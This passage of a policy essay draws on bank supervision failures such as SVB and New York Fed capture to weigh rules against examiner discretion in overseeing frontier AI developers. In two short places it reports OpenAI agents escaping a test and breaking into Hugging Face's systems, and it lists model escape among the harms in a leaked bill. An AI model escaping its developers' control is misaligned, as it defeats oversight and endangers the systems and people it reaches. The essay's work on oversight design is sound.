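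Randal Quarles, the Fed's head of supervision for most of this period, had principled reasons for wanting more restraint. In a 2020 speech, which Conti-Brown and Vanatta quote, he argued that discretionary supervision "sits uncomfortably with the responsibilities of government in a democracy". His successor, Michael Barr, led the review, so it isn't a neutral account of Quarles's tenure. Barr had also been in charge for the last eight months before SVB failed, when supervisors still moved slowly.

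Congress had also loosened the rules. Under the requirements in force before 2019, SVB would have been about 9% short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022. The review found that those stricter requirements would have made the bank more resilient, though they might not have saved it.

### How procedure discourages judgement

Tarullo thinks supervision would sometimes fail in this way even under leaders who wanted it to be strict. An agency's leaders can't watch what every examiner does, so they give examiners a growing list of priorities. An examiner who works through the list can show her superiors that she has done her job. If she neglects it to pursue an unusual danger, she may be reprimanded. The longer the list gets, the less time she has for such dangers.

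Approval procedures also make a supervisor more cautious. If her superiors reject an order she proposes, she loses standing with colleagues, and the bank may hear about it and take her next demand less seriously. Tarullo has asked many supervisors why the prospect of blame for a failed bank doesn't outweigh these concerns. They generally reply that a failure is unlikely and years away, while the consequences of ignoring their leaders' priorities are immediate.

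The same incentives can lead examiners to make too many findings about minor problems. An examiner may write up a small flaw in a listed area to prove that she looked, or insist on a "best practice" when the bank's own method works just as well. A bank can therefore receive dozens of demands while its supervisors miss the problem that causes it to fail.

This fits much of the evidence from SVB. Tarullo reads the documents as showing that supervisors concentrated on the bank's process for managing liquidity and paid too little attention to how little liquidity it had. The Fed inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) recommended guidance requiring staff to assess both future risks and relevant financial indicators.

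One failure is weak evidence about supervision in general, though. Liberty Street Economics points out that even a prudent bank with good supervisors can fail through bad luck, so the failure alone isn't enough to establish who was at fault. Tarullo adds that decisions look worse once people know the outcome, and that nobody publishes a report when supervisors prevent a failure. There is stronger evidence against SVB's supervisors than the bank's failure, because their own letters record problems that they failed to get fixed.

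### The American changes of 2025 and 2026

Under leaders appointed by President Trump, the American agencies have moved back towards rules. On 27 August 2026 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many banks, issued a joint regulation that took effect on 2 November. According to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026), it contains the first binding definition of "unsafe or unsound practice", the phrase on which the agencies' power to issue formal orders largely rests.

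A practice now counts as unsafe or unsound if it departs from generally accepted standards of prudence and, if continued, is likely to materially harm the bank's finances or present a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). Practices that have already done such damage also count. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) notes that examiners must meet much the same standard before issuing a matter requiring attention, although a violation of banking law is enough by itself. Consumer Finance Monitor expects the biggest change for banks to be that examiners must connect a finding to objective facts and a material financial risk, and can no longer rely on a flaw in a bank's written procedures.

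The Fed didn't join the regulation but adopted similar standards through guidance. In November 2025 it also changed its ratings for large banks, so a bank with satisfactory capital and liquidity can count as "well managed" even if its governance and controls are deficient. In April 2026 it began requiring special approval for examinations that compare a practice across several banks.

Supporters have a reasonable complaint about the old system, in which even an informal notice could lead to a lower rating and a blocked merger. According to the law firm Winthrop & Weinstine, banks objected for years that examiners were inconsistent, issued more and more of these notices, and made demands unconnected to the law or to any material financial risk. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, thinks the regulation could curb overreach and reduce compliance costs, provided habits inside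 the agencies also change. The OCC (2026) says it will make examiners prioritise material financial risks over policies, process and documentation. Even Tarullo, who calls the new focus "badly misguided", agrees that some findings were excessive.

He objects that a faulty process may be the only visible sign of a financial risk. If a bank never checks the model that estimates its losses, no harm appears until a shock shows that the model was wrong. By the time an examiner can prove that harm is likely, it may be close. According to Banking Dive, the GAO reminded the Fed that Congress wanted action before a bank's financial condition deteriorates. Another Banking Dive article describes research by Klein and Connell suggesting that the Fed had already been escalating fewer problems to enforcement actions than the OCC and FDIC. They found it "even more perplexing" that the Fed would then adopt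 its new principles. But they acknowledge that fewer orders could also mean the Fed's banks had become more compliant.

SVB is a useful test of both arguments. Examiners who focused on material financial risk would have looked at its uninsured deposits and bond losses, which mattered far more than most of the 31 findings. But its August 2022 ratings were satisfactory for capital and liquidity and deficient for governance. Under the Fed's new system, those ratings would have made SVB a "well managed" bank seven months before it failed. And in 2021, when interest rates were near zero, an examiner would have struggled to show that the bank's weak controls were likely to cause material harm.

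Much depends on how the agencies interpret the definition. A practice with a 10% chance of destroying a bank is not "likely" to harm it in the ordinary sense, but it could still present "a material risk of loss" to the insurance fund, in which case examiners could act. If the agencies read that phrase broadly, the regulation may mainly remove trivial findings. If they require proof that a loss is probable, examiners will have trouble acting on risks that are unlikely in any one year but disastrous when they happen.

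### Too much discretion, too little, or no will to act?

The savings and loan crisis is the clearest case of too much discretion. The Bank Board could lower capital standards and loosen accounting rules, and it did both to put off closing insolvent thrifts. A law like the one passed in 1991 would have made this harder, but Congress might have suspended it because there still would not have been enough money to close the thrifts.

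Northern Rock's supervisors at the Financial Services Authority (FSA) had wide discretion but made little use of it. Binding liquidity rules might have limited the damage, but the FSA already had the authority to question how the bank funded itself. Britain responded by demanding more judgement from supervisors, which makes sense only if the problem was that they had exercised too little.

Evidence that supervisors had too little discretion is harder to find. The best example is SVB, where the constraint was informal. The law gave supervisors enough power, but hurdles inside the Fed made it slow and risky for staff to act on what they saw. They could have lowered SVB's ratings sooner, and they needed no special judgement to enforce the liquidity regulation that SVB had broken.

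Supervisors' unwillingness to act therefore explains more of these failures than the choice between judgement and rules. Supervisors can fail to enforce a rule as easily as they can fail to voice a judgement, and political pressure, career worries and the hope that a problem will solve itself encourage both. Prompt corrective action helps with the final decision to close a bank, but not with the earlier decision to take a problem seriously.

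For that earlier stage, Tarullo suggests the modest remedy of a fixed procedure for deciding whether to escalate a concern, with named officials and a deadline. The OCC already has part of this. The GAO found that the OCC generally follows its procedures for turning concerns into enforcement actions, and that these include recording disagreements between examiners and their superiors. Such records don't force anyone to act, but people can use them after a failure to see who had wanted to act.

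## How much discretion should an AI overseer have?

Bank supervisors have had decades to learn which numbers belong in a rule, but nobody yet knows which test score indicates that an AI model is dangerous, or which safeguards would be enough. That is a reason to give AI examiners wide discretion. The risk is that officials can also use discretion to favour or punish particular companies, and the failures in banking suggest that they often use it to put off a decision. The right amount of discretion therefore probably depends on the task. Examiners should be free to ask for almost anything, but they should have less discretion over imposing penalties and the least over whether to act at all.

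### The case for supervision

Wills proposes that legislatures bar companies from certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless they submit to supervision. Supervisors would get regular reports on a company's tests and safety measures. They could also read internal documents, observe meetings and interview employees at any level. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes to the model or, in extreme cases, revoke the company's licence.

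Wills expects supervisors to start gently, for instance by passing on one developer's good safety practices to the others. Governments would learn about the industry before committing to detailed rules, and could tighten oversight quickly if evidence of danger emerged. Companies would have a reason to be open, because supervisors could treat them more lightly if they were.

His full paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, sets a strict test for using supervision. Other kinds of regulation must be unable to achieve the aim, the aim must outweigh the dangers of giving officials discretion, and supervision must be able to achieve it. Wills thinks frontier AI meets all three conditions. The third is the most doubtful, because it depends on whom governments can hire.

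The largest banks get much closer attention than AI developers would if supervisors examined them only when they were about to release a model. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people working exclusively on each of the eight largest American bank holding companies. Such teams read daily and weekly reports, meet managers regularly, and sometimes study a single subject in depth. Some American examiners work in the banks' offices, but British supervisors generally don't, so close supervision doesn't seem to require a permanent presence on site.

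The argument for copying this continuous, dedicated supervision in AI is that a model can do harm long before its release. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 had escaped from a test, and an examination timed to a product launch might never have covered that test. Developers also use their newest models internally to help build the next ones. Supervision this close would be affordable because there are few frontier developers. A team of 20 for each of five companies would require only 100 examiners.

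Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors knew about many of its problems and still acted too slowly, which is a reason not to expect too much from this approach. AI examiners could also share those supervisors' habit of checking procedures more closely than results. For instance, they might confirm that a developer has a testing department without ever repeating one of its tests.

### Uncertainty, overreach and the lack of a yardstick

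Wills acknowledges that companies may not know how to satisfy a supervisor who has wide discretion. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, reply that frontier developers can cope because they are few and rich. That is probably right, but uncertainty can also weaken the incentive to be careful. If a developer can't tell whether $50 million of safety work will spare it a delay, it has less reason to spend the money.

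Supervisors may also overreach. Wills worries that their remit will grow until it distracts them from the most serious risks, and that zealous supervisors will hold back useful products. He would limit supervision to the most serious risks and to the companies with the most capable systems.

The lack of agreed safety measures is a harder problem, because it weakens the case for both rules and judgement. A legislature can't sensibly require a particular safeguard if nobody knows whether it works. Schuett and colleagues argue that regulators will find it much easier to assess a company's safety practices than to specify them in advance. A developer could submit a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that its system is safe enough, and an examiner could look for flaws in it.

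That is plausible, since people can often spot a bad argument without being able to write a good one. But examiners also need a standard for "safe enough". Even American bank examiners, who share a rating system and have a century of bank failures to learn from, differ in how strictly they judge the same bank. AI examiners would probably disagree more. A developer that fails an examination might then learn only that its examiner was strict.

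### The case for rules

A developer can read a rule and plan for it before spending money on training. A rule also applies to competitors. Anthropic said that other public models could find the same software flaws as Fable 5. Under a rule against models with that ability, officials would have had to check those models too.

Rules make political favouritism harder, because a minister who wants to help one company has to change the rule for all of them, usually in public. Rules also make decisions easier to review. A judge can check whether a model scored above 50% on a set test, but will struggle to say whether an examiner was right to feel uneasy about it. Politicians can still influence how a rule is written, or quietly tell officials not to enforce it.

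The choice also depends on cost. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares rules, which lawmakers spell out in advance, with standards such as "take reasonable care", whose content officials or judges settle after people have acted. Rules typically cost more to write, but standards cost more to apply because each company has to guess what the standard requires and an official then has to work it out again. People are also more likely to follow a rule when they can cheaply find out what it requires.

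A rule saves staff time when the same question keeps coming up and the answer stays the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI rule takes 100 days of staff time to write and 5 days to apply to each model, while a standard takes 10 days to write and 15 to apply. The rule takes less time overall once officials have applied it to more than nine models. If they examine five models every three months for two years, the rule takes 300 days and the standard takes 610. But if new techniques force officials to rewrite the rule every three months, it takes 1,000 days.

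Rules about models can become outdated quickly. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a threshold set at today's frontier will soon cover much smaller companies, which may be unable to comply. Thresholds can also miss dangerous models. Many thresholds were set before "reasoning" models existed, and would not have covered them even though they were plainly at the frontier, because these models get much of their ability from extra training after the main training run. Ball would regulate the company instead of the model, because companies change less quickly. He prefers competing private bodies to a central regulator, but a government supervisor could also define its remit by company.

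### From principles to rules, and sometimes back

Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with broad principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", and turning them into specific rules as knowledge grows. Meanwhile, regulators would closely monitor how developers interpret the principles and urgently build their own expertise. A few requirements could be specific rules from the start, such as a list of the information developers must report about their models.

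Schuett and colleagues base this advice on seven assumptions, including that the risks are poorly understood, that safety practices are still immature, and that developers know more than regulators but have weaker reasons to protect the public. They say a more rule-based approach might be better if these assumptions fail. None of the seven is about whether politicians will misuse a regulator's discretion, although they mention elsewhere that principles can lead to bias and arbitrary decisions. This omission is serious in the United States after the events of 2026, but it matters less where the overseer is better protected from politicians.

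Regulators sometimes move from rules to principles rather than the reverse. American nuclear regulators began with detailed requirements and moved towards principles from the 1990s. Their rules had failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident, and critics still considered them too burdensome. They could start with rules because the military developed nuclear technology first, so the government initially knew more than industry, whereas in AI the companies have most of the knowledge.

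### An invented case: a score of 48%

In this hypothetical case, a rule requires extra safeguards, such as stricter checks on users, for any model that scores at least 50% on a test of 200 tasks involving dangerous viruses. A developer reports that its model completed 96 tasks, or 48%. It gave the model one attempt at each task, a plain instruction and no tools. Testers can often get much better results from the same model by letting it search the internet, write programs and try again after a mistake, which they call elicitation.

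Even by the developer's own standard, 48% isn't clearly below the limit. With only 200 tasks, chance can move the score by about seven points either way, so the model's real success rate under these conditions could be from 41% to 55%.

A rule-bound examiner can check that the developer used the right test and counted correctly. She must then let the model through without extra safeguards. If a serious attempt at elicitation would have raised the score to 63%, this is a dangerous mistake, and she may suspect it. If another model scores 51% only because some tasks had leaked into its training data, she must demand safeguards that it doesn't need.

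An examiner with discretion can ask how the developer ran the test, then repeat it with tools and ten attempts per task. If the model now scores 63%, she can require the safeguards. But ten attempts may be unrealistic, because an amateur might not know which of ten answers was right. She may also treat two developers differently even though both reported 48%. Or she may accept the developer's assurance that a fuller test would have produced a similar score, much as Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors accepted the bank's own account of its liquidity shortfall.

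Now suppose the examiner must repeat the test within 14 days of any reported score of 40% or more. She must then use her judgement to either require the safeguards or sign a written explanation of why they aren't needed. If she misses the deadline, the safeguards apply automatically, so she can't leave the question open.

To compare the results, suppose that 100 models have reported scores between 40% and 49%, and that 40 of them would pass 50% with serious elicitation. The examiner judges each model correctly 80% of the time. Without a trigger, she acts on half of her concerns, because acting means a dispute with the developer and perhaps with her own superiors. With the duty to explain, she acts on three quarters of them.

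| Type of examiner | Dangerous models that get safeguards (out of 40) | Other models that get safeguards (out of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the 50% rule | 0 | 0 |
| Uses judgement and always acts on it | 32 | 12 |
| Uses judgement but acts half the time | 16 | 6 |
| Uses judgement, with a trigger and a duty to explain | 24 | 9 |

The trigger catches eight more dangerous models than hesitant judgement does, but it also imposes safeguards on three more harmless ones. That trade is worthwhile if the safeguards cost little and an attack would be terrible. But the three-quarters figure is a guess, and nobody seems to have measured how much a duty to explain would change AI examiners' behaviour, since they might learn to write the same safe paragraph every time.

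A developer could also respond by making even less effort and reporting 39%. The number that triggers action still comes partly from the company, which is also a weakness of prompt corrective action in banking. The examiner would therefore need to repeat a random sample of low-scoring tests.

Much of the trouble in this case comes from a badly written rule. A better one could specify the tools and the number of attempts, and compare the top of the margin of error with the limit. At 55%, this developer would then have needed the safeguards without any examiner having to use her judgement. But the rule would work only until somebody found a better method of elicitation, which might take a few months.

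### Current laws and proposals

Existing laws and recent American proposals leave very different amounts to officials' judgement.

| Law or proposal | Settled in advance | Left to officials | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Roughly which models count; reporting deadlines | Whether a developer has dealt with its risks properly | Yes, for the Commission |
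| California's SB 53 | Which companies count; what they publish and report | Mainly whether to sue | No |
| Anthropic's leaked bill | The size and causes of the harm | Whether to go to court | Only for a court |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Still under discussion | Whether a model is unsafe | Yes, but the company can sue |
| Amodei's November plan | A waiting period | Whether training is too risky | Yes, even during training |

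The EU's law gives its overseer the most discretion of any now in force. It presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, though the developer can argue that it doesn't. Developers' main duties, to assess and reduce the risks, are broad. Companies that sign the voluntary code of practice must write their own safety frameworks and state how much risk they will accept.

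Even the code's firmer parts need interpretation. Companies that sign it must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, but somebody has to decide which breaches are serious. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that the code calls for interpreting its commitments in light of their purpose, because AI is developing quickly.

Since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to evaluate a model itself. It can require safeguards if the evaluation gives it serious and substantiated concerns, and it can also restrict or recall a model. In the invented case, it could therefore investigate what was behind the 48%. Schuett and colleagues recommended a similar arrangement, including a regulator with enough expertise. But the Act doesn't oblige the Commission to decide within 14 days or to explain why it has left a model alone.

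California leaves most of the judgement to the developers. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework containing their own thresholds for dangerous abilities, and follow it. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. A developer that had promised only light testing could probably report its 48% figure without breaking its framework. New York and Illinois have also based their laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

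Anthropic has supported quite different amounts of discretion for AI overseers within a few months. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, wrote in June 2026 that the release of models that fell short of high safety standards "should be blocked or reversed". According to The Decoder, Anthropic's policy framework that month would have let a government agency block or withdraw models that posed an unacceptable risk.

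The draft bill that leaked in October was much narrower. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that to block a model, the Commerce Department would have to convince a federal court that there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyber attack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency or official could suspend a model.

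Commerce would probably lose in the hypothetical case, because a score of 63% is evidence that a model could help somebody build a weapon, but not that anyone is about to do so. Critics complained that the draft would make it harder to stop dangerous models than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, would. They also objected that outside evaluators would not need a licence. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Anthropic promised to rewrite the part of the draft that overrides state laws.

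There is still a reasonable argument for involving a court. Anthropic lost its two best models in June because of a private letter from one department, and an administration would find it harder to use a judge against a company it disliked. But the court doesn't have to come first. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft by Senate negotiators that would let the government block a model and the company then challenge the decision. If a case takes three weeks, Anthropic's bill could leave a dangerous model in use for that time, while the Senate's could keep a safe one off the market. The first mistake may be irreversible, because users could copy a model whose weights are public or carry out an attack in the meantime.

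In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation based on risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit on AI that builds better AI, and control over the pace of development. The government could block risky training. This would take a good deal of judgement, because officials would have to predict what a model could do. The speed limit is closer to a rule. A developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build its successor. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic already runs a 14-day version internally.

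A waiting period is easy to check and difficult for a politician to apply to only one company. But somebody has to define "much stronger". Developers now update their models almost weekly, so a developer could make the same total improvement through many small updates without ever having to wait. The delay also does little good unless examiners use it to study the model.

Congress may soon have to choose among these ideas. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects legislation to become more likely when Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, though the White House may resist.

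### Which tasks suit rules, judgement or a trigger?

How much discretion an examiner should have depends largely on how much harm her mistakes would do. A needless question takes up a few hours of a developer's staff time, so a law can safely let her ask many questions. A needless ban can cost billions of dollars and may serve a political purpose. Failing to act when she should is the easiest mistake to hide, because it leaves no decision for anyone to review.

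| Approach | Tasks it suits |
|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Deciding which companies to supervise; setting what they must report and when; waiting periods |
| Judgement | Choosing what to investigate; deciding whether a test drew out a model's real abilities; assessing a safety case; giving informal advice |
| Trigger that forces a decision | A score near a limit; a safeguard that somebody has broken; a serious incident; a known problem that the developer hasn't fixed by the deadline |

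Blocking a model requires both fixed rules and discretion. A trigger can force the examiner to consider blocking it, and she then has to judge whether the danger is serious enough. A fixed time limit, like the 72 hours that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed, can end her order unless a court extends it. She should have to give written reasons whether or not she blocks the model.

The law could also require the overseer to check each year which judgements its examiners keep making the same way. On Kaplow's reasoning, those are the ones worth turning into rules. For example, if examiners have demanded ten attempts per task in each of the last 20 examinations, developers should be able to read that requirement before the next one.

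## Who checks an overseer that is independent and uses judgement?

Protecting an overseer from politicians removes one of the usual checks on officials. If the overseer also has discretion, courts become a weaker check, because they can't easily overturn a judgement that no rule governs. Such a body could oversee AI too leniently, too harshly or inconsistently for years before anyone could prove it.

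Bank supervisors are already hard to check. Most of what they tell banks to do isn't legally binding, as Tarullo notes, but banks usually do it anyway, which leaves no order for a judge to review. Congress can't easily check supervisors either, since it never said how safe banks should be.

### One bank, two sets of examiners

Comparing agencies' average ratings doesn't show which agency is more lenient, because banks can choose their supervisor. A lenient agency may attract risky banks and therefore give many bad ratings. In 2007, for example, the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision after its previous regulators became more critical of its business.

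*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) avoided this problem by using a 1994 law under which federal and state examiners take turns with most state-chartered banks. Each turn lasts 12 or 18 months, depending mainly on the bank's size, so neither side chooses which examiner comes at a given time. The study compared each bank's ratings with its earlier and later ones from 1996 to 2010. A bank's condition might worsen over those years, but there was no reason for it to worsen whenever the federal examiners were due.

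Federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades and 69% of the downgrades to a 3 or worse on the five-point scale. State examiners made 38% of the downgrades but 55% of the upgrades, so they partly undid the federal decisions. Most examinations did not change the rating. But in a first federal examination, downgrades outnumbered upgrades by about 7 per 100 banks, and in the state examination that followed, upgrades outnumbered downgrades by about 5 per 100. The gap between federal and state examiners was widest in the score for the quality of a bank's management, which probably depends most on judgement.

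Disagreement alone doesn't show who was right, but states whose examiners were especially lenient compared with federal ones had more bank failures, and their banks had repaid less of their federal bailout money by 2012. When the gap between a bank's federal and state ratings was one standard deviation larger, the bank was about 40% more likely to end up on the list of problem banks. Federal strictness didn't seem to slow lending growth, although the strictly supervised banks that Correia and colleagues studied in the 2008 crisis lent less.

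These are correlations. Also, a country that never had a problem bank would probably have too little lending. Agarwal and colleagues wrote in 2013 that inconsistency makes regulation less effective, but in the version published in 2014 they wrote only that it may. One of them, Lucca, worked for the New York Fed, which is on the federal side of the comparison.

State examiners were most lenient where local unemployment was high, and where their agencies were short of money and skilled staff. The study found no sign that corruption or the hope of a job at a bank explained the leniency. Examiners can evidently go easy on local firms without being bribed or pressured by politicians. A body overseeing AI in a place that depends on one developer for jobs and taxes might likewise go easy on that developer.

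### How capture happens

Examiners may come to serve the firms they oversee because they hope to work for them, start to see things as the firms do, or need the firms' cooperation to find anything out.

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected the online CVs of about 34,000 people who had worked for American bank regulators. More of them left for industry when enforcement was strict, the opposite of what we would expect if banks rewarded lenient regulators with jobs. This fits what the paper calls the "regulatory schooling" theory, in which banks pay for people who know the rules well, and strict enforcement makes that knowledge more valuable. Under this theory, a regulator who wants a good job later has a reason to be strict, but also a reason to favour needlessly complicated rules.

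The evidence is fairly weak, as the three economists admit. They measured enforcement by agency, state and year, so they can't tell whether the people who left were the strict ones. A bank in trouble might also hire a lenient examiner for his contacts. They also cite an older study of the Federal Communications Commission, in which commissioners who later joined the industry had voted in its favour more often during their last year in office. So the hope of a job probably distorts some decisions, even if it doesn't make bank supervision lenient overall.

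A shared outlook is harder to measure. The best-known evidence comes from the New York Fed, which supervises several of the largest American banks. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its staff had missed the dangers that led to the 2008 crisis. According to ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation, Beim and his team interviewed dozens of employees. His report described examiners who were afraid to contradict their bosses, and managers who watered down findings to reach consensus. One supervisor told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Beim says that senior officials asked him to delete the remark and that he refused.

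He recommended hiring experts who would speak up. Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with more than 13 years' experience in compliance, joined the New York Fed in October 2011 and worked inside Goldman Sachs. The Fed fired her seven months later. By then she had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings.

Many of the recordings concern a deal in which the Spanish bank Santander would pay Goldman about $40 million to hold some shares for it, so that Santander would need less capital. Michael Silva, who led the New York Fed's team at Goldman, called the deal "legal but shady". His team found a clause that seemed to require the Fed's consent, but moved on when a Goldman executive explained that it didn't. After the meeting, an examiner worried that too much pressure would discourage Goldman from disclosing such deals in future. The law requires banks to give the New York Fed the information it asks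 for, but this examiner behaved as if he depended on Goldman's goodwill.

The Santander deal is weaker evidence of capture than it sounds. The Fed's top lawyer had warned Silva against claiming powers the Fed didn't have. In testimony printed in the Senate Banking Committee's *Regulatory Capture* (2015), Dudley said that his staff had vetted the deal, that it was legal and public, and that Spain's central bank had no objection. Critics could fairly accuse a supervisor of overreach if he blocked a legal transaction because he disliked it.

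The dispute over Segarra's finding is more troubling. She had concluded that Goldman lacked a company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. A week before she lost her job, her boss spent 40 minutes trying to make her change that conclusion. She offered to submit it and let her superiors overrule it, but her boss didn't accept this. The New York Fed says it dismissed her purely for poor performance, and some colleagues had complained that she was abrasive. Even if her finding was wrong, overruling her in writing would have left a record of both opinions.

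### Moving examiners and adding second opinions

The New York Fed requires examiners to move to another bank after three to five years. This limits long friendships, but if capture can set in within three weeks, rotation comes too late to prevent it. Rotation also replaces people who know a bank well with people who don't. Nobody seems to have measured whether it makes examiners stricter.

The evidence on second teams is better. Before the 1994 law, federal and state examiners typically both examined a state-chartered bank each year. Once the examiners began taking turns, these banks got better ratings and reported fewer bad loans than similar banks whose supervision hadn't changed. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that alternating was more lenient than having the tougher examiner there every time. So a second overseer seems more useful working alongside the first than taking turns with it.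 The law also needs to settle whose opinion prevails when the two disagree. A congressional investigation of Washington Mutual, the largest American bank ever to fail, blamed delays caused partly by inconsistent oversight from the bank's two regulators.

Second opinions are, in one respect, easier to get on AI models than on banks. Two teams can test identical copies of a model in the same week without seeing each other's results, and if they disagree, they can look for the reason. A bank will have changed by the time another team arrives a year later.

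Comparing one practice across several firms is another way to test an examiner's judgement. An examiner who has seen only one developer's safeguards may not realise that they are unusually weak. Dudley said that such reviews protect against capture by drawing on examiners from many banks, but he gave no figures. The Fed has since made these reviews harder to arrange.

Statistics will help less in AI than in banking because AI has so few firms. Suppose two equally strict teams each examine ten models in a year, and one fails six while the other fails three. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time. An overseer would need several years of results, or both teams testing the same models, to show that one team was too lenient.

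The Fed also moved its important decisions about large banks to a committee. When Dudley testified, the New York Fed had 3 of its 16 members. A bank would find a committee harder to win over than a single official. But Beim had found that consensus was part of the problem, and the supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank lost months seeking it. A committee is safer if one member can record a dissent without persuading the rest.

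### Limits on later jobs

Under American law, a bank's senior examiners must wait a year after leaving the government before they can work for that bank. PBS reported that Sheila Bair, a former head of the FDIC, wanted to ban regulators for life from working for firms they had regulated. That would remove the temptation to go easy on a future employer, but Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* reports a warning from Lucca and his co-authors that it could also put good people off the job. In their data, 88% of those who became bank regulators in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later. More educated staff tended to leave sooner.

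In AI, a lifetime ban would also clash with rotation. An examiner who had spent a few years at each of the handful of main developers could never work for any of them. A ban of about a year looks more sensible, together with a rule that examiners must step back from a case as soon as they discuss a job with the firm. Neither rule would prevent leaks, though. The day before the Senate hearing, news broke that a former New York Fed examiner who had moved to Goldman had been getting confidential information from an old colleague.

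### Appeals and protection for examiners

The 1994 law also required the banking agencies to offer banks an internal appeal against examiners' decisions. An appeal can correct harshness or a factual mistake, but no bank will appeal a rating that is too good. An AI overseer could balance this by also letting examiners appeal to someone outside the chain of command when a superior softens a finding.

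Segarra's lawsuit shows why examiners may need such a right. She sued under a law that protects bank examiners who report a possible violation of a "law or regulation". A federal judge dismissed the case in 2014 because Goldman had at most departed from an advisory letter that had no legal force, according to Insurance Journal (2014). The judge also ruled that the law protects people who disclose information to a third party, but not those whose bosses ask them to alter it, ProPublica reported. An appeals court upheld the dismissal, according to the Associated Press.

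The courts never decided whether her finding was correct. But on this reading, an examiner has the least protection when she relies on judgement rather than a binding rule, which is when her superiors can most easily press her to change her mind. A law setting up an AI overseer could explicitly protect staff who refuse to alter a finding, while still letting their superiors overrule them in writing.

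### Inspectors general and reviews after failure

Inspectors general audit an agency from within and report to Congress. They can read confidential files, so they are better placed than journalists or courts to judge an examiner's work. After traders in JPMorgan's London office lost about $6 billion in 2012, the Fed's inspector general examined how the New York Fed had supervised the bank. Senator Joe Manchin said at a hearing that, according to the inspector general's report, lax supervision had contributed to the loss.

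When a bank failure costs the deposit insurance fund a large sum, American law requires an inspector general to review the bank's supervision. Such reviews produced much of what the public knows about Silicon Valley Bank. But they come too late to save the bank, and they miss careless supervisors whose banks happened not to fail. An AI overseer shouldn't wait for a catastrophe to learn whether its examiners are competent. Near misses, like the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026, could also trigger a review, and an inspector could reopen a random sample of cases in which nothing went wrong.

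The reviewers need protection as well. President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025.

### Why bank examinations are secret

American bank supervisors keep their ratings and most of their findings confidential, and a bank may not publish its own rating. The main reason is that depositors who learn of examiners' doubts may start a run and destroy a bank that could have recovered. Secrecy also encourages people to speak openly. Beim thinks his inquiry got frank answers because everyone expected the report to stay internal.

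But the same report found that excessive secrecy had slowed the New York Fed down and helped some of its staff protect the banks they supervised. Outsiders couldn't correct this because they couldn't see it. Publicity later had some effect. After Segarra's recordings came out in 2014, Goldman changed its conflict-of-interest policy, and the Fed said it would look at how it treats dissenting examiners.

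But publication only works if people pay attention. The commission investigating the financial crisis had released Beim's report in 2011, among hundreds of other documents, and almost nobody noticed.

### What could an AI overseer publish?

The argument about bank runs mostly doesn't apply to AI. A developer may lose customers or investors after a bad test result, but the result doesn't make the model more dangerous the way a bad rating can make a bank insolvent. The argument about openness is stronger, at least where access is voluntary, because a developer that fears embarrassment can refuse to take part. A legal right of access would largely solve that problem.

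AI also has reasons for secrecy that banking mostly lacks. A full report might reveal a developer's training methods to competitors, or show attackers how to get past a model's safeguards. But a statement that a model gave dangerous help with viruses, or that the examiners disagreed, is much less useful to an attacker than the prompts that worked, so a complete halt like the one in June 2026 goes too far.

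Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, propose a tiered system for important decisions about AI. A supervisor reads the full record. The public gets a summary of who made the decision, whether anyone challenged it and what happened. Anything missing from the summary needs a stated reason and a time limit, and the existence of the record is never secret. The names of those who objected stay with the supervisor, so that junior staff can object safely. The proposal mainly concerns decisions inside AI companies, but an overseer could apply something similar to its own work:

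| Information | Who sees it at once | When the public sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Which model the overseer examined, what it decided and who was responsible | Everyone | Immediately |
| Test methods, results, margins of error and anonymous dissents | The developer and outside reviewers | Within about 60 days, without dangerous details |
| Ways around the safeguards | The developer and reviewers with security clearances | After a fix, if publication is then safe |
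| Training methods and other trade secrets | The developer and reviewers bound to secrecy | After a fixed period, or never |

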